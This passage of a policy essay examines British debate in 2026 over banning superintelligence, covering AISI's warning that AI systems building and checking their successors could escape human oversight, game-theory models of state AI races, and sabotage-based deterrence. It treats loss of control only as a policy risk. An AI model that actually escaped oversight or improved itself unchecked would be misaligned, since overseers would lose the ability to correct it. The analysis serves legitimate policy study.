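Lloyd ended with the argument that probably matters most to the government. She said that Britain's resilience depends on "being competitive in an AI-enabled world", and that it matters who builds the models and the infrastructure. She cited more than £500 million for British start-ups through a sovereign AI unit, and five "growth zones" where the government would help companies build data centres faster.

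Lord Markham, a Conservative, made the argument more bluntly. He thought that superintelligence would probably be a winner-takes-all contest, and he worried more about North Korea or al-Qaeda building it first than about the West building it first. He said that nuclear weapons need enriched uranium and huge facilities that other countries can see, yet North Korea still built them. He believed that superintelligence would take fewer resources and be easier to hide, so a one-sided moratorium would restrict Britain while others carried on.

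This is a serious objection to Britain stopping alone, but a weaker answer to Lord Hunt, who had asked about an international moratorium. The al-Qaeda example is also implausible while the most advanced training needs enormous data centres and billions of pounds, though it would become more plausible if the cost fell far enough.

How much leading in AI would protect Britain depends on the threat. Having good AI of its own would be a real defence against a hostile state using powerful AI that the state could control. It would hardly help Britain to be the country that built a superintelligence nobody could control. Hunt, like Lord Browne, argued that no nation had an interest in that outcome. Lloyd addressed the threat from a hostile state but mostly left the loss of control to AISI. The measures she listed would also do more to help British companies use AI and start businesses than to put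 Britain ahead of the American laboratories.

### What ministers turned down in 2026

The government has rejected proposals more modest than a ban. One was Sobel's "kill switch" amendment on data centres, which would have left AI research lawful until an emergency arose. Ministers intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which will apply tougher security rules to data centres and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Those rules should help to protect data centres from attackers, whereas Sobel's amendment was meant to protect the country from an AI system running inside a data centre.

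In September the government refused to back the Sobel bill. The clearest ministerial statement from that month is a short letter from Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, to Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee. Narayan (2026) wrote on 23 September that the government's "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people, and that it was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". He did not mention the bill. His wording would allow a prohibition, a new regulator or no new law at all, so it commits the government to very little. But he did at least change the emphasis by putting safety first, whereas Lloyd had begun her speech in January with AI's potential to transform the economy.

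Byrne's committee soon gave him something more specific to consider. In the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat MPs identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, including the lack of any power to stop unsafe development. They want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The bill would create a regulator, separate from AISI, that could:

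- require independent checks of developers' safety claims
- pause high-risk training and testing
- delay or prohibit the deployment of a model
- suspend a service if its risks can't be controlled.

Under this plan, ministers would decide how much risk society should accept, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Keeping AISI out of enforcement might help it stay on good terms with the laboratories, though they would know that its evidence was being used to regulate them.

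The Sobel bill names a kind of AI that nobody may build, whereas the committee's proposal would have the regulator judge each project by its risks. That avoids the problem of defining superintelligence, but it would be very hard for the regulator to recognise a dangerous training run in time and then withstand pressure from a company that had spent heavily on it. The MPs also calculated that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that businesses will adopt it more readily if they trust it. This challenges the idea that safety rules must reduce growth, although the £400 billion is an estimate of what AI might add, not of what the rules would add.

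### What AISI told the Prime Minister

Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of Commons select committees, on 30 November. Sobel was among the MPs present. Three days earlier, a cyberattack had hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, and officials had taken services offline as a precaution. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack pointed to AI tools, and that there was no evidence so far that anyone had taken personal data, according to the Liaison Committee's *Evidence from the Prime Minister* (2026).

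Byrne asked Burnham how Britain would defend itself against such attacks and against AI that advances faster than people can make it safe. Burnham answered that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined, according to Byrne's transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Some of that rise may come from people looking harder for signs of AI. A ban on superintelligence would also do little about criminals using today's tools, who are a different problem from a system that escapes everyone's control. The attack helps explain why AI had become so urgent for the government, but the argument about control rests on AISI's letter.

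AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Their main worry is that companies now use AI to build their next models, and that this appears to be speeding up development. Inc. Russia's account of the letter gives the figures behind it:

| Company | Measure | Early 2026 | Later in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of research tasks in which its Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision | Under 1% (February) | 26% (August) |
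| OpenAI | AI agents' work that an average researcher manages each day, in eight-hour working days | About half a day | Nearly six days |

Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous process for developing new models. If such a process emerged, each AI system could build a better one, and changes that used to take years might take much less time. AISI calls this recursive self-improvement. The institute also warned that signs of it might appear only once it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*.

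AISI thinks the danger could arise even with people still involved. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than researchers can check, the company has to give some of the checking to other AI systems. Any mistake those systems miss can affect the next model, which may help build and check the one after it. So a laboratory could lose track of what it was making while its staff were still approving the work. This seems the most persuasive part of the letter, because it assumes only that companies do more of what they already report doing.

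The directors acknowledged weaknesses in their case. They do not know when development will speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power or new training data could slow it down, as could AI's difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Much of the evidence also comes from the developers' own assessments. Those companies might exaggerate their progress to impress investors or play it down to avoid regulation, so it is unclear whether the figures are too high or too low. The OpenAI figure measures how much work the agents do, not how much useful research they produce.

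Burnham read out AISI's caveats but went a little further than his advisers. He said the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the letter, but in Byrne's transcript they are Burnham's own comment, made between two quotations from the letter. He also used "tipping point" in more than one sense. In his office's statement, it is the moment when AI can improve itself without human direction. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he told the committee that AI could "tip into a technology that creates significant harm", which could describe a much wider range of problems.

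### Burnham's four principles

Burnham wants G20 leaders to adopt what he calls a Manchester compact in November 2027. He gave the committee four principles as a starting point:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers are open with governments and the public about the risks they know of, and report incidents quickly.
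3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts can check whether developers are managing the risks. Burnham suggested that these experts might work inside the laboratories.
4. **AI for good.** Developers direct AI towards uses such as science and medicine, and keep powerful models away from people who would misuse them.

AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, where Britain takes over the presidency. Inc. Russia says they would be voluntary for the industry and cover risk management, the monitoring of advanced models and openness about automated research. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

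At home he is setting up a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, to pursue the opportunities of AI as well as manage the dangers. He admitted to the MPs that he "had to be persuaded" to put an AI minister in the Cabinet and was now extremely relieved that he had. The Budget added £500 million to the £200 million from the last spending review, but that money has to pay for cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils as well as the testing of advanced AI.

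### How the principles differ from a ban

The Sobel bill would ban people from building a certain kind of system. Burnham's principles describe how developers should behave, but they do not prohibit any system, set a point at which training must stop, or impose a penalty for continuing.

Suppose a laboratory wants its AI agents to design the next model, with no person choosing the goals or methods or approving each important stage. Under the Sobel bill, its managers could go to prison for pursuing that aim. Under Burnham's principles, the laboratory might be able to go ahead if it told the government, let outside experts in and kept a working way to interrupt the agents. If the experts decided that the interruption would not work, they could report this, but the principles give no one the authority to halt the project.

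The principle of control comes closest to a prohibition. If humans must always retain control over AI, then presumably nobody may build a superintelligence that humans can't control. Supporters of a ban could accept that principle, but they would disagree with the government about what should happen while nobody knows whether control is possible. The Statement on Superintelligence would prohibit development until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Burnham has not said whether developers must show they can control a more powerful model before training it, or only promise to monitor it afterwards.

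AISI knows of no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques will be adequate for much more capable systems. If the principle of control required developers to provide such evidence in advance, they would have to stop building those systems until they had it, which would in effect be a moratorium. If it only required them to monitor their models and report problems, they could continue much as they do now. The principle's wording could support either policy, and the government will have to choose between them when it turns the principles into standards.

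The government has good reasons to leave the choice open for now. Burnham called the principles the start of a conversation, and Washington might refuse to join one that opened with a British demand for a ban. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on this through the G20 but needs the support of the United States and China. The principles also apply to systems that exist today, so nobody has to agree on what superintelligence is before using them.

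But Burnham also told the MPs that waiting for the summit in November 2027 would be too late. He has promised that before then he will chair a committee, strengthen Britain's cyber defences, pay for more testing and publish voluntary standards. These measures are useful, but none of them would oblige a laboratory to stop. Byrne asked him whether the companies would follow the principles, and mentioned that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the laboratories had told him governments needed to intervene. If they meant it, they might not object strongly to a law, which would also cover any company that changed its mind.

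### What the British public thinks

Voters seem to want stricter rules than ministers have offered. YouGov polled British adults for ControlAI in January 2025, and Time magazine reported the results the following month. Of them, 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI models, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems are safe before releasing them. Only 9% trusted technology executives to act in the public interest when discussing regulation.

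A campaign group paid for the poll, which is a reason for some caution, although YouGov is an established pollster. The poll also predates the incidents of 2026, and opinion may have changed since. The larger problem is that most people have had little reason to think about superintelligence, and those who favour a ban in principle might feel differently if they expected it to lead to the loss of British jobs or thought other countries would ignore it. Support for requiring proof of safety is broader and probably firmer, since people already expect such proof for medicines and aircraft. That requirement is also closer to what Labour promised in 2024 than to anything the government has done so far.

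## Why states race, and when stopping is in their interest

A government can believe that superintelligence is dangerous and still build it, if it expects a rival to do so anyway. Opponents of a ban often describe the competition between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by competing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither competed. This description fits only if the danger is small enough compared with the benefit of winning. If it does fit, asking either country to stop means asking it to act against its own interest. A simple model from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, shows how small the danger has to be.

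### A model with two states

Suppose that two equally matched states each choose whether to build superintelligence or restrain themselves, without knowing what the other will do. The outcome depends on five quantities:

- V, the value of leading
- W, the loss from falling behind
- L, the loss each state suffers in a catastrophe
- p, the probability of catastrophe if one state builds alone
- q, the probability of catastrophe if both build.

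Presumably q is higher than p, because two projects can go wrong instead of one and because rivals in a hurry may cut safety work.

| | Rival restrains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains** | 0 | −W − pL |
| **State builds** | V − pL | (V − W)/2 − qL |

Even if only one state builds, both bear the risk pL, since a catastrophe would harm both. If both build, each has an even chance of leading or falling behind, which is worth (V − W)/2 on average.

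If its rival holds back, a state gets V − pL from building and 0 from holding back, so it builds if **V > pL**. If its rival builds, the state gets (V − W)/2 − qL from building and −W − pL from holding back, so it builds if **(V + W)/2 > (q − p)L**.

A state whose rival is holding back has to weigh the prize against the whole risk of catastrophe, but if the rival is already building, the state weighs the prize only against the risk it would add by joining in. A 20% chance of catastrophe is therefore an excellent reason to want a rival to stop, but a much weaker reason to stay out once the rival has refused, because staying out would not remove that risk.

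### The same states with different beliefs about risk

Let V = W = 10 and L = 100, so that a catastrophe is ten times as bad as leading is good. Changing only the probabilities gives three different games.

| Game | p | q | Building alone | Restraining while the rival builds | Both building | What each state does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5% | 8% | 5 | −15 | −8 | Builds whatever the rival does |
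| Trust game | 20% | 25% | −10 | −30 | −25 | Restrains only if the rival does |
| Safe restraint | 20% | 35% | −10 | −30 | −35 | Restrains whatever the rival does |

In the prisoner's dilemma, both states build and each get −8, when they could have had 0 by both stopping. Each would gain 5 by breaking a promise to stop while the other kept it, so a promise alone is not much help and an agreement would need penalties.

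In the trust game, neither state wants to build alone. Each would build only if it feared the other was building, so an agreement has to remove that fear. In the game of safe restraint, a state would stop even without an agreement. It would still want to persuade its rival not to build, because it gets −30 if the rival builds by mistake and 0 if neither builds.

The numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real values of p and q. But V, W and L are the same in every row, so even if two states' ambitions and fears stay fixed, their beliefs about the risk determine which of these games they are in.

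The incentives change with other values. If p is 5% and q is 20%, a state gains 5 by building alone but loses 20 if both build, so each wants to be the only builder and has a reason to commit itself early. The result also depends on the assumption that V equals W. If AI's benefits spread so widely that a state lost only 2 by falling behind, and q were 2%, both states would be better off racing than holding back. People who think the danger is slight and the benefits will spread can therefore consistently oppose a ban.

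*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, calculates the threshold in a similar model. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the competition stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the probability of catastrophe passes 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. According to the post, the loss from falling behind does not affect this threshold. The same is true here, since W does not appear in V > pL. Fear of losing, however great, is therefore no reason for a state to break an agreement that its rival is keeping, though it does make the state more anxious about whether the rival is keeping it.

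### Does any state gain from superintelligence?

Lord Browne concluded in his commentary for RUSI that all governments should in principle be able to agree on a ban, since no state has an interest in AI that nobody can control. In the model, p is close to 1 for that kind of AI. Building it would bring an almost certain loss of 100 for a prize of 10, so Browne is right about this kind of AI.

A government that races to build superintelligence expects to control it, or at least thinks it has a good chance of doing so. Browne's argument will persuade that government only if it shares his belief that scientists have no foreseeable way to control AI cleverer than themselves. They disagree about how likely humans are to keep control, and an appeal to shared interests can't settle that.

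Lord Hunt came closer to admitting this in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* (February 2026), where he accepted that the major military powers have a "clear incentive" to seek a decisive advantage through superintelligence. He answered that they might lose control of their own armed forces, because they are embedding AI in military systems. That is a reason to think p is high, but it might not persuade a general who trusts his engineers.

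Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, distinguish two military advantages that superintelligence might give a state. One is "subnuclear dominance", such as a cyberweapon that could destroy a country's critical infrastructure. The other is a "strategic monopoly", which would leave rivals entirely at that state's mercy. A state might gain a strategic monopoly by finding every enemy submarine and mobile missile launcher, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. A superintelligence might also speed up the invention of every later weapon. If so, V and W are both enormous, and W might be nearly as bad as L for the loser.

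*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this premise for the sake of argument and argues that it counts against racing. In the paper's account, a decisive advantage requires a very sudden leap in ability, because rivals could keep up with slow progress or interfere before it finished. The advantage must also be great enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The paper argues that three dangers follow from these assumptions.

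- **War.** A nuclear-armed rival that expects to lose its deterrent has a strong motive to attack the project first, perhaps with a limited strike that it hopes will not escalate.
- **Loss of control.** The leap that makes superintelligence decisive also leaves engineers little time to develop methods of control. If they fail, they will have lost control of something stronger than any army.
- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controls the system at home has a decisive advantage over fellow citizens too. An American project meant to defend democracy could make a coup much easier.

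In the model's terms, the dangers of war and a coup make leading less valuable, while the danger of losing control raises p. This is a problem for people who argue both that superintelligence would be decisive and that developers could manage it comfortably. But the argument shows only that the prize and the danger grow together, not which grows faster, and Katzke and Futerman explicitly take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

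They also give an example in which a rational state builds superintelligence despite the risk. In it, the United States is close to superintelligence and believes that building it carries a 10% chance of losing control. It builds because it believes that, if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. With these figures, an agreement would have to bring the chance of China building it below 10% for the United States to do better by holding back.

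### How sure a state needs to be

In the trust game, an agreement can work even if cheating is still possible. With the numbers above (p of 20%, q of 25%), a state does better by restraining itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above one-third. If the loss from falling behind were 40 instead of 10, that chance would have to be above two-thirds.

Katzke and Futerman argue that a state needs little confidence in its rival's restraint to justify holding back, because mutual restraint is so much better than a race. They value mutual restraint at 10, a successful betrayal at 2, a mutual race at 1 and being betrayed at 0. (Their printed table appears to swap the two betrayal payoffs, but their meaning is clear from the text.) On those figures, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They conclude that states might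 need little enforcement, which seems too optimistic. The threshold depends heavily on numbers they chose, and a government that believes its survival is at stake may want much better odds.

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organisation RAND, uses a similar model in which each country chooses between developing AI at a normal pace and at an accelerated one that gives up some safety. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work, which is a lower bar than superintelligence. In this model, countries face a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from getting ahead exceeds the expected harm from the extra danger. When it doesn't, they face a trust game, which the report calls a coordination game.

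They find no game in which a country restrains itself whatever its rival does, because they assume that the danger is equally great whether one country accelerates or both do. In the model above, that assumption would make q equal to p, so joining a race would add no risk and a country would always join. They acknowledge that relaxing it could change their results. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also written for RAND, Root (2026) lets the risks accumulate and finds that this could create conditions for cooperation.

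Abraham and colleagues also consider countries that repeatedly choose between careful development and rushing until one of them builds AGI. Cooperation is then easier while AGI still seems far off, provided that careful development leaves them better off in the meantime than a mutual rush. A country that cheats early faces years of retaliation, but one that cheats just before the breakthrough may face none. This supports the campaigners' view that an agreement would be easier to reach before superintelligence is close, although governments tend to feel less urgency then.

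In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a moratorium. Two of them work for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, and the paper has not been peer reviewed. In their model, a state can either pause or race, and winning the race carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states with a winner-takes-all prize, their formulas give these results.

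| How predictable the race is | Both race if catastrophe is less than | Each pauses whatever the other does if it is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Quite predictable | 1.6 times as bad as winning is good | 8.9 times |
| Less predictable | 0.8 times | 2.2 times |

Between the two thresholds, the states are in a trust game. The thresholds fall when the race is less predictable, because a state has less reason to accept danger if cutting corners might not win it the race.

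Unequal states may behave differently. In the more predictable version, a leader with a 90% chance of winning if both states race or both pause will pause whatever its rival does once catastrophe is about as bad as winning is good. The laggard keeps racing against it until catastrophe is 3.7 times as bad as winning is good, because it has little chance of winning otherwise. Pausing therefore doesn't guarantee that others will follow the leader, even when everyone agrees about the danger.

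Roussel and colleagues also claim that governments increasingly see the danger, citing expert statements, polls and the safety institutes founded since 2023. Most of this evidence comes from Western countries and international summits, and it is little help in predicting how a Chinese or American leader would weigh the risk of catastrophe against the chance of winning the race.

### What the companies' offers reveal

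Demis Hassabis's conditional offer to back a pause fits a trust game better than a prisoner's dilemma, in which Google DeepMind would do better to keep going after everyone else had stopped.

A company in a prisoner's dilemma has good reason to make the same offer, because it wants its rivals to stop first. Hunt found no sign that the companies could or would carry out such a pause. Anthropic's six-week delay is better evidence of its beliefs, because it requires a sacrifice, though not a large one, and does not depend on anyone else.

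Some of the executives' risk estimates are high enough to make these offers plausible. According to *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of disaster at 10% or more. If they also think disaster would be far worse than winning would be good, they should prefer a general halt to a race and not want to break the halt. Their companies keep building, which could mean they do not trust one another or that they value winning more than these calculations assume.

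Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that voluntary industry pauses can change much, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance. They seem right about a pause by one company. An agreement among all the leading laboratories would matter more, but governments would still have to decide whether to allow it.

### How racing makes the technology more dangerous

These results depend heavily on the difference between p and q, so it matters why a race would be riskier than a single project. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) offered an early explanation in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team gets a random level of capability, then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety. The team with the highest score builds AI first, and its safety level is the probability that the AI works as intended. If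 the AI doesn't work as intended, the result is a disaster for everyone.

The model also includes enmity between teams, which ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Because no team can drop out, the model describes how carefully teams build while racing and is little help in judging whether they would accept a ban.

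Its surprising result concerns information. Suppose that the teams are bitter enemies and that capability ranges from 0 to 2, so that talent can matter more than recklessness. The formulas then give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

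A team that doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own, cannot tell whether cutting corners would win the race or only risk disaster in a race it would have won anyway. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to cut corners. When everyone's capability is public, the danger comes from close races. At maximum enmity, a leader who is 0.3 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster, while a lead of a full point allows complete safety.

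Armstrong and colleagues also found that openness can be safer than secrecy when teams are less hostile and capability matters less. They assumed that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, instead assume that a lead improves a state's chances without guaranteeing victory. They call a race "decisive" if a small lead makes victory very likely, and they find that decisive races are usually more dangerous. In their model, if each state knows its own capability, making all states' capabilities public raises the danger when the race is highly decisive and lowers it otherwise.

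Their historical examples show both effects. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the United States was far behind. It built missiles quickly, and by 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's 4. Accurate information might have calmed that race. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, however, the Americans learned correctly that they were slightly behind in space, and they hurried to catch up. These cases illustrate the model but hardly prove it, because many other things influenced both governments.

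If AI systems begin to design their successors, as AISI fears, a lead of a few months could grow quickly, and each laboratory would have more reason to cut corners to gain one. This complicates Burnham's call for transparency. Telling governments about dangerous behaviour should help them see the risk, but publishing exactly how close each laboratory is to the front could encourage those just behind to race harder. A transparency rule could require laboratories to report dangerous behaviour to governments without making them publish how close they are to the front.

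Hostility between rivals matters as well as how close the race is. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a laggard does not use a risky technology before catching up with the leader if the two are only moderately hostile or if the laggard is not very capable. Diplomacy that made Washington and Beijing less afraid of each other could therefore reduce the danger even without a treaty on superintelligence.

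### Deterrence by sabotage

States might also stop each other by force. Hendrycks and colleagues, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, by anything from secretly spoiling a training run to bombing a data centre. Expecting this, no state would try. Hendrycks and colleagues believe the great powers are already in roughly this position, because AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.

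Sabotage could change the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which building alone was worth 5. If a rival had a one-in-three chance of wrecking the project, and this left the builder with a payoff of −10, the expected payoff from building alone would fall to zero. The state would then have no reason to build if its rival held back, even though its beliefs about catastrophe had not changed. The main attraction of the idea is that states don't have to agree about the danger, because a state that thinks superintelligence is perfectly safe may still fear for its data centres.

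For this kind of deterrence to work, states need to know what would provoke an attack. The trigger for nuclear retaliation is fairly clear, because a country knows when it has been bombed, but a dangerous AI project may look like an ordinary one for a long time. Hendrycks and colleagues propose communicating clearly how a conflict would escalate, building data centres far from cities and being more open about what happens inside them. They say defining the thresholds for an attack and monitoring rival projects are among the problems with no neat technical solution.

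Two of their critics, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), discuss deterrence and international cooperation as promising strategies in *Against racing to AGI*. But they doubt that deterrence could do more than slow AI down, and they warn that it could lead to military escalation. If developers made their projects very hard to hack or sabotage secretly, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. A government would then have to choose between starting a war and letting its rival finish. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has proposed changes that he thinks the scheme needs to meet the conditions for deterrence.

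Katzke and Futerman had described a related dilemma a few months earlier. Rivals will steal an American project's results and keep up if their spies can get into it, but may attack the project if they can't. The danger is greater because the companies that make the most advanced chips are concentrated in Taiwan. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis over the island more likely to lead to war.

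A treaty with inspections looks safer than a system in which each state guesses what its rivals are building and decides whether to bomb it. But without a treaty, the threat of sabotage might still give the leading states some reason to hold back. That threat might also make a treaty more appealing to them, as a cheaper way to protect their data centres.

### What the models leave out

Companies do most of the building, and their interests differ from those of states. Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, and a company expects to bear only 20 of it because the rest would fall on the public. If the probability of catastrophe is 20%, the company weighs an expected loss of 4 against a prize of 10, so it builds. A state with the same beliefs would count the full loss, expect to lose 20, and hold back. A law against superintelligence could correct this by making the company bear more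 of the loss. The interests of company and state would differ less if the catastrophe killed everyone, including the company's managers.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three companies, using a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the scenario, a full-speed race has a 75% chance of catastrophe. If outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it, the chance falls to about 40%. The paper treats 75% as the top of a range and also tests a case in which the same rules cut the chance from 25% to 10%. These figures are assumptions, but the paper finds that removing the contest between the companies closes most of the gap between racing and coordination in every case it reports. That would be encouraging for a regulator whose companies were all in one country, but the British government has little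 power over American or Chinese companies.

The models also mostly assume that both sides see the same risks. If one state believes the figures in the prisoner's dilemma, with a p of 5%, and the other believes those in the trust game, with a p of 20%, the first will build whatever its rival does. The second would prefer that both halt, but it knows the first will build, so it builds too. Since one confident state is enough to start a race, convincing evidence of the danger might do more to prevent one than another appeal for trust, if both governments believed it.

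A leader's interests can also differ from the country's. Roussel and colleagues point out that an American president faces an election cycle, which may favour quick gains over long-term safety. One reader of the LessWrong post suggested that a person in power might rush towards superintelligence hoping it would stop them from ageing. That would make V much larger for the leader than for the country.

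The most important omission for Britain is a third state that is not a leader. Such a state would suffer in a catastrophe like the others, but it is much less likely to win the prize. If it would fall behind whether or not it builds, W gives it little reason to join the race. Armstrong and colleagues' results suggest that its withdrawal could even help the others, since the chance of disaster in the table above is lower with two teams than with three. But those teams are equally matched on average, and a weak third team would probably change the leaders' behaviour much less by dropping out.

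Such a state can also prepare for a race that it cannot stop. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) advises the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster rather than on winning or slowing the race. Under this strategy, the United States would make its AI systems more resilient and develop defences against rivals' military AI. Britain could do some of this while seeking a ban, and it has more reason than the United States to prepare for decisions that other governments will make.

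## What Britain would gain and lose by acting alone

A domestic ban would stop people in Britain from trying to build superintelligence and anyone from running it in a British data centre. In the speech Pinsent Masons reported, Sobel warned of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres". But a system that nobody could control would be about as dangerous to Britain if it ran in Texas. How much safer the ban would make Britain therefore depends on how much of the world's most advanced work happens there and whether that work would end or move abroad.

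### Britain's share of the work

Britain matters more for its researchers than for its computers. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance, China has 15%, and Britain's role is marginal. Companies rent many of these machines remotely, so a supercomputer's location does not determine who uses it. But American and Chinese developers also account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models, according to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, which uses figures to August 2026 from the research group Epoch AI.

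Britain has plenty of data centres, but much of their capacity runs ordinary websites and business software. *Mapping the UK's data centres build-out* (2026), from the trade policy research centre CITP, counted 348 working sites at the end of 2025, with 2.0 gigawatts (GW) of electrical capacity. Another 0.87 GW was under construction, and 10.88 GW more was in the pipeline. Computer Weekly's *Data dive* forecasts a total of 4.9 GW by 2030, below the 6 GW of AI-capable capacity the government says Britain will need.

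Even Britain's most publicised AI project was small by world standards. Stargate UK, which OpenAI announced in September 2025, was to start with up to 8,000 Nvidia chips and might have grown to 31,000. By January 2026 the world had the equivalent of more than 15 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. If each of the 31,000 chips had the computing power of four H100s, the finished project would still have had less than 1% of that total.

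Britain's AI researchers are harder to count, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI calls the city its largest international research hub, according to City AM's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*. Better methods can matter as much as more chips. In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, written for ControlAI, Leahy and Alfour cite an estimate that GPT-2, an early language model, may have cost about $43,000 to train and that an equivalent model now costs about $73. Some of that saving presumably comes from cheaper hardware, but a few researchers in London with a good idea could plausibly do more to hasten superintelligence than a large British data centre.

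Britain also has Arm, the Cambridge company that designs processors used alongside many AI chips. The Sobel bill would not stop Arm from designing chips. However, ControlAI's definition of automated AI research includes AI systems that design or test specialised AI hardware. Arm could therefore commit an offence if it let such a system work without human approval at each important stage. The same would apply to the chip start-ups the government wants to support.

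The British government is investing far less in AI than American companies are. In June 2026 a minister told the Lords that the government was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, meaning AI capabilities that Britain can rely on and influence. Of this, £500 million was for British AI companies and £1.1 billion for hardware, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026). Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, in a report for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, expected the biggest American technology companies to spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in a single year. The British total is about 0.3% of that.

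The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* concludes that Britain "cannot and should not" try to compete in training frontier models. If that is right, a ban would mostly restrict the London staff of American-owned companies and would not deprive Britain of a leading model of its own. It would still affect Ineffable Intelligence and Cosine, two companies working on models that have investment from the government's sovereign AI fund.

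### How quickly the work could move

Moving banned work to a country where it is still legal would take anything from a day to several years, depending on what had to move.

- **Training runs** could move almost at once. Researchers in London can already use computers in America. To escape the ban, a company would mainly have to transfer responsibility for designing the run to staff abroad.
- **New projects** could start elsewhere before the ban took effect. Parliament would probably spend months on the bill, and it would come into force three months after royal assent, so Google would have plenty of time to give its next project to a team in California.
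- **People** would move more slowly, because they need visas and have families, and some would refuse to go.
- **Data centres** can't move, but a company can cancel an unbuilt one very quickly.

A British ban would have its best chance of directly reducing the danger if some researchers chose to stay and do other work rather than move abroad. A gifted researcher who switched to medical AI in London would no longer contribute to frontier AI. If she continued her old work in San Francisco instead, the world would be no safer and Britain would lose the tax she paid. Leahy and Alfour point out that AI researchers already move between countries fairly readily. Their examples include Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder whose new company they place in Israel; Yann LeCun, who was setting up a company in France; and employees of Western laboratories who went to Chinese companies.

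The United States became a less certain refuge for researchers escaping a British ban in June 2026, when the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from two of its most advanced models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. A British researcher who moved to California could find herself locked out of the model she had gone there to build. She might go to Paris or Toronto instead, or stay at home. The order lasted less than three weeks, so it may not have put many people off.

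Relocation might even make the danger slightly worse. Ministers can win concessions from a laboratory in London, which has to obey British law, by threatening new rules, but they would lose that leverage if it left. The work might also move to a country whose government examined it less closely than AISI does. But AISI already tests models that American companies build in America, so it might still test the models of a laboratory that left.

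### Investment and jobs

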